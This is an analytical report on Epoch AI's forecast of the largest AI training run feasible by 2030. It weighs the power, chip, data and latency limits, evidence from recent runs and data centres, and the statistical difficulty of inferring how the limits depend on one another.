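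For a 2e29 FLOP run to have a 50% chance of being feasible, all the ceilings would have to be twice as high as Epoch AI's ranges suggest. For a 66% chance, they would have to be 3.6 times as high. If only the power ceiling were 3.5 times as high, the chance would be 49%. Even with unlimited power it would be only 65%, because chips or data can still limit the run.

Not every assumption is cautious. Epoch AI notes that its latency estimate may be too optimistic, that its data ceiling leaves out mixture-of-experts models, and that its 26% share for one run is about ten times what frontier runs used in 2025.

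### Training on less data

Epoch AI estimated that developers could stretch a fixed amount of data by up to a factor of 3,000 beyond the usual 20 tokens per parameter. Later experiments support a much smaller factor.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tested the idea with only 200 million tokens of text. Even with the number of passes and the learning rate tuned for each model size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The usual rule gives 10 million parameters for that much text, so larger models stopped helping somewhere between 60 and 140 times that size. A stretch of 3,000 times would mean a model with 30 billion parameters.

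Developers can also train on the same text several times. A 2023 study found that about four passes cost almost nothing compared with fresh data, that useful gains continued to about 16 passes, and that they ended by 40, according to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026). Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth*, measured the value of repeated text directly by comparing models that reread their data with models that saw only fresh data. They found that a token in the second pass is worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens falls to half after a number of passes given by

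critical passes ≈ 2.7 × (D / N)^0.24,

where D is the total number of training tokens, including repeats, and N is the number of parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, this is about 5.5 passes.

With 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's fitted law predicts that a model of 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 passes does best. Within the range they tested, any further compute makes the model worse. The predicted best run uses about 35 times the compute of a single-pass run sized by the usual rule. But Epoch AI's central case already assumes five passes, which allow a run 25 times larger than a single pass. On this evidence, the data ceiling can rise only about 40% above that case.

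*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers can use more compute on the same data. It finds that each extra pass does more damage than the last, so a developer with plenty of compute should train a larger model with fewer passes. With 500 million unique tokens, the researchers doubled the compute and used their law to choose the model size and number of passes for both runs. The first run had 700 million parameters and five passes, and the second had 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell from 18.5 to 17.7. The larger run used about 270 times the compute of a single pass, or 11 times what Epoch AI's five passes allow.

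If the data ceiling rises elevenfold, the median of the minimum rises from 1.0e29 to about 1.3e29. All these experiments used models thousands of times smaller than a 2e29 run would produce, so the factor by which the data ceiling rises could be quite different at that scale.

### Making more data

Synthetic data could raise the data ceiling further, but it would need twice the compute. Epoch AI pointed to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, as a precedent because it used about 100 times more compute to simulate games than to train its network. But a Go program can check its own data because the game has clear rules and a winner, while most writing has no such test.

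Since then, developers have used trillions of tokens of synthetic text. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a training mix of 20 trillion tokens that included more than 8 trillion synthetic ones, about 6.5 trillion of which came from rewriting web documents in other forms. Arcee trained its model on 17 trillion tokens from the mix. A 2e29 run needs about 820 trillion tokens under the usual rule, so the synthetic tokens would cover about 1% of that.

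Rewriting also requires source text. Text that models generate without a source can lead to model collapse, in which successive generations of models lose the rarer features of human writing. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) therefore calls it essential to ground synthetic text in source documents. *BeyondWeb* (2025), which tested rewriting on models of up to 8 billion parameters, says that researchers still don't fully understand when it works. This research is good evidence that developers can get more out of existing text, but weak evidence that they can replace it at a scale of hundreds of trillions of tokens.

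### Building power plants and spreading out

Power is the ceiling developers can most easily raise by spending more. In 2024, a gas plant cost about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 with equipment to capture its carbon dioxide, while the chips that used a kilowatt cost about $17,000. Epoch AI estimated that paying for all the necessary plants and fuel would add 20% to a developer's hardware costs. It expected this share to double by 2030 because computing per dollar doubles every two years but computing per watt doubles only every three, so each dollar of chips will need about twice as much power.

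The US has also built at this speed before. It added a net 250 GW of gas capacity from 2000 to 2010, or 25 GW a year, so the 8 GW for one run is about four months of building at that rate. But Epoch AI expects a rapid expansion to take three to five years from the decision. To have power at the start of 2030, the decision would have to come by the start of 2025 for a five-year project or the start of 2027 for a three-year one, so it is already too late for the slower projects. New gas plants may also need pipelines. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have promised to be carbon neutral by 2030, and carbon capture at gas plants is untested at scale.

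Epoch AI's power ceiling already allows for spreading a run over several sites, so evidence that this works makes the range more credible but doesn't raise it much. In the method from *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), each site trains for many steps before the sites combine their updates. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a 12-billion-parameter model trained this way across four US regions matched the quality of single-site training. The links between sites carried 2 to 5 gigabits a second, and the method needed 236 times less bandwidth than keeping the sites constantly synchronized.

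A 2e29 run under the usual rule would produce a model of about 41 trillion parameters, more than 3,000 times larger. Even if the method worked perfectly at that size, it would remove only the bandwidth limit, and that limit lowers the median power ceiling by about 10%.

### What developers can't speed up

If developers could double the power ceiling with their own plants and remove the data ceiling, the median of the minimum would be about 2.1e29. That is almost exactly the published headline figure, and a 2e29 run would have a 52% chance of being feasible. If half the compute went into generating data and the forecast counted only the final training, the median would fall back to about 1.1e29.

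In this more favourable case, chips would set the limit in 40% of futures, up from 23%. Chips also have the fewest workarounds of any input. Epoch AI considers power more flexible because the energy industry is less concentrated, whereas new chip factories need huge investments and highly specialised workers. Given the lead times for capital projects, a leading-edge factory that isn't already under way will probably come too late for 2030.

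Some of the obstacles to getting more power also take a long time to overcome. A developer with its own gas plant can avoid the wait for a transmission line but not the wait for transformers. Outbidding other customers for existing electricity is also difficult, because regulators oversee what US utilities charge.

The four ceilings also leave out limits that no one has estimated. Epoch AI later listed tight regulation as a possible cause of a slowdown, but the 2024 ranges reflect it only indirectly, through power. If something outside the four ceilings had an independent 15% chance of preventing a 2e29 run, the 52% chance that the run is feasible would fall to 44%. That 15% would have to be 38% to cancel the whole gain from doubling power and removing the data ceiling.

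## Can the forecast be checked against the training runs that happen?

A finished training run can show that the forecast was too low, but not that it was too high. If a developer trains a model with 5e26 FLOP, every ceiling was at least that high at the time. If no run reaches 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2030, an input may have run short, or developers may have preferred smaller models.

OpenAI had used roughly 100 times more compute for each numbered generation of GPT, but GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI chose this smaller run in 2025 even though its ceiling hadn't fallen. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later.

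Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, the later phase that includes reinforcement learning. Around September 2024, researchers found techniques that made extra post-training compute at least as useful as extra pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training matches one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the old post-training. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, more post-training data and more time, while Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. None of the four ceilings measures the shortage of post-training data, which was a bottleneck.

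### Where the record stands

The largest published estimate for a training run is still Grok 4's, at about 5e26. The headline figure of 2e29 is 400 times larger. Starting from Grok 4's release in mid-2025, growth of four times a year would reach it in 4.3 years, in late 2029, and growth of five times a year would reach it in 3.7 years, in spring 2029 (calculated here).

Grok 4 was ahead of the path that starts from Llama 3.1 405B and grows 4.1 times a year, which had reached only 1.6e26 FLOP when Grok 4 came out. The path caught up around May 2026 and reached about 1e27 in November (calculated here), so the largest known run is now behind it. But larger runs may be missing from the published record. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6, yet Epoch AI's summary of its data in September 2026 still named Grok 4 as the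 largest known run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. Even if no larger run has taken place, growth of 4.3 times a year from Grok 4's compute, starting in November 2026, would reach 2e29 by the end of 2030 (calculated here).

The published estimates also vary in quality. Epoch AI inferred Claude 3 Opus's training compute, 1.6e25 FLOP, from the model's benchmark scores. That method looks risky after GPT-5, because a model can now score well with much less training compute.

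We used the fitted ceilings, treated as independent, to calculate how much a completed training run changes the forecast. Grok 4 barely changes it, because it rules out only the futures in which the largest feasible run is below 5e26, about 0.3% of the total. A run of 5e28 at any time before 2030 would rule out about a third of the futures. The median largest feasible run would then rise from 1.0e29 to 1.9e29, and the chance that a run of 2e29 is feasible would rise from 32% to 48%.

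Finished data centres give better lower bounds on the power and chip ceilings than finished models do. Colossus 2 has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. In six months at 40% utilisation it could perform 1.9e28 FLOP, which is about 38 times Grok 4's training compute and roughly the bottom of Epoch AI's range for the power ceiling in 2030. On the same assumptions, Meta's Hyperion site could perform 4.7e28 FLOP once it reaches 3.7 million H100-equivalents, which is due by January 2028 (both FLOP figures are calculated here). If Hyperion reaches that capacity on time, the power and chip ceilings must be at least that high, whether or not Meta trains a model that large, but the data ceiling would remain just as uncertain.

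### What the lowest ceiling hides

Even if we could replay the years to 2030 thousands of times, and each time record the largest feasible run and the input that limited it, we could not tell from those records how the ceilings depend on one another.

Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved this for survival experiments. An animal exposed to several diseases dies of whichever would kill it first. Its age at death is the minimum of several "potential survival times", and the experimenter sees only that minimum and the cause. Forecasting the largest training run poses the same problem, with FLOP in place of age and scarce inputs in place of diseases.

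The table shows why, using an invented example with four equally likely futures and ceilings in units of 1e29 FLOP. The power ceiling stays the same throughout, but the chip ceiling has three versions.

| Future | Power | Chips, unrelated to power | Chips, scarce when power is | Chips, plentiful when power is scarce | What an observer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1, limited by power |
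| B | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1, limited by power |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2, limited by chips |
| D | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3, limited by power |

The last column is the same in all three versions. In futures A and B, power stops the run at 1e29, and the observer learns only that the chips would have allowed a larger run. But the gain from more power depends on which version is true. If developers removed the power limit, the average run would be 3e29 in the first version, 2.5e29 in the second and 3.5e29 in the third.

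Tsiatis proved that, whatever the true dependence, there is a set of independent survival times that gives exactly the same ages and causes of death. His construction takes the rate at which surviving animals die of each cause at each age, and treats each rate as a separate risk that would act the same way alone. The result fits the data perfectly but can still be badly wrong. In one of his examples, 74% of animals would survive to age 3 if the first disease were the only one, but assuming independence gives 47% (both percentages calculated here from his formula). He therefore warned that a good fit does not confirm independence.

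Observed limits on training runs can't confirm Epoch AI's correlation of 0.5 between growth in power and growth in chip production. If a simulation with that correlation matched every observed limit, a simulation with independent ceilings and different ranges would match them equally well. A forecaster who trusts the published ranges has a little more to test, because the correlation then raises the chance that a 2e29 FLOP run is feasible from 32% to 37%. But telling those two chances apart reliably would take about 700 independent outcomes (calculated here), and the 2030 forecast will have only one.

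*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) establishes conditions under which adding explanatory variables makes the dependence recoverable despite Tsiatis's result. The equivalent here would be to compare developers that differ in how easily they can get power and chips. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, and they all depend on the same chip industry.

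A more practical solution is to measure both supplies directly, since analysts can count chips even in a year when power is the limit. This gives a separate range for each ceiling. It helps much less with estimating the correlation between them, because six years of annual growth rates with a measured correlation of 0.5 would be consistent with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.9 (calculated here).

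### What to measure before 2030

Power is the most valuable ceiling to measure, because it sets the limit in about 59% of futures, while latency does so in under 1%. To estimate how much each measurement could help, we calculated the effect of halving the spread of one ceiling at a time, keeping its median unchanged and assuming the ceilings are independent.

| Spread halved for | Median of the minimum | 80% interval of the minimum | Width |
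|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0e29 | 1.2e28 to 6e29 | 50-fold |
| Power | 1.3e29 | 3e28 to 4e29 | 14-fold |
| Chips | 1.3e29 | 1.3e28 to 6e29 | 49-fold |
| Data | 1.3e29 | 1.8e28 to 7e29 | 39-fold |
| Latency | 1.0e29 | 1.2e28 to 6e29 | 50-fold |

Better knowledge of chips raises the median but barely narrows the interval, because the very low outcomes come mostly from power and data. Even exact knowledge of the latency between servers in 2030 would not change the forecast.

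Evidence on data-centre power is also fairly precise. OpenAI has disclosed using 0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 GW at the ends of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts the last figure to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, and gets 1.64 million in a separate estimate from OpenAI's cloud spending. An error of about 30% is small compared with a hundredfold range for the power ceiling.

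The next test could come in 2027, for which OpenAI's internal forecast is "low double-digit" gigawatts, according to Epoch AI, which uses 12 GW as an example. If OpenAI could use 80% of that for one run, the run would have 9.6 GW, more than the 8 GW forecast for 2030 in the 2024 report. With a third of it, the run would have 4 GW (calculated here). If OpenAI passes 10 GW on schedule, the low end of the power range will be hard to defend, but if it stalls at around 5 GW, the range will be more credible.

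Data on chip shipments narrow the uncertainty about the chip ceiling. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, after the world's stock tripled during the year. The 2030 median requires 385 million by the end of 2029. To reach that, annual additions would have to grow about 1.95 times a year from roughly 13 million in 2025, which would bring the stock to about 95 million at the end of 2027 (calculated here). This growth rate is a little lower than the 2.1 calculated earlier because the starting stock is larger. Sold chips take time to install, so 16 million of the 20 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two.

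The share of chips that goes into one run affects the power and chip ceilings equally, so measuring it would narrow both. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. Since research took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, final runs may use around 5% of its total compute (calculated here, combining two different years). The 2024 model assumed 80%. The gap partly reflects developers' choices, but if the share stays this low as the industry grows, 80% will look increasingly like something a developer would do only in an emergency.

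Utilisation matters just as much in Denain and Wu's calculation. They assumed that chips reach 15 to 35% of their top speed in pretraining but only 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning, and their appendix gives an even lower range of 1 to 10%. These figures are for Nvidia's H800, which has slower connections than the H100. If a 2030 run were mostly reinforcement learning and averaged 10% utilisation instead of 40%, the median of the minimum would fall from 1.0e29 to about 3e28 (calculated here). Utilisation figures for large reinforcement-learning runs would therefore be among the most useful evidence developers could publish.

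Forecasting questions on training compute are easier to find, but they are about which runs will happen rather than the largest run that is feasible. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 1e27 FLOP before June 2027. In December 2025, the consensus in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was 81% for a US developer and 55% for one elsewhere. The initiative will accept the developer's own compute figure or, if there is none, Epoch AI's estimate, even a speculative one, so a run that nobody has estimated may not count.

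These odds are nearly a year old, but newer ones wouldn't narrow any of the four ceilings. Colossus 2 could perform 1e27 FLOP in about ten days (calculated here), so the odds depend on whether a developer chooses such a run and whether the public finds out. Metaculus' *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP)* (2022) collects forecasts of the largest run's size by various years, which are more informative than odds on a single threshold but also depend on developers' choices.

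Investment choices can keep the largest actual training run well below the largest feasible one. In the conservative scenario of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), investment in a single cluster stops at $30 billion because progress disappoints. At the 2024 report's prices, that buys 3e28 FLOP in three months or 6e28 in six (calculated here), even if power and chips would allow more. A question on whether one company will have 8 GW of AI capacity by the end of 2028 would bear much more directly on what is feasible in 2030.
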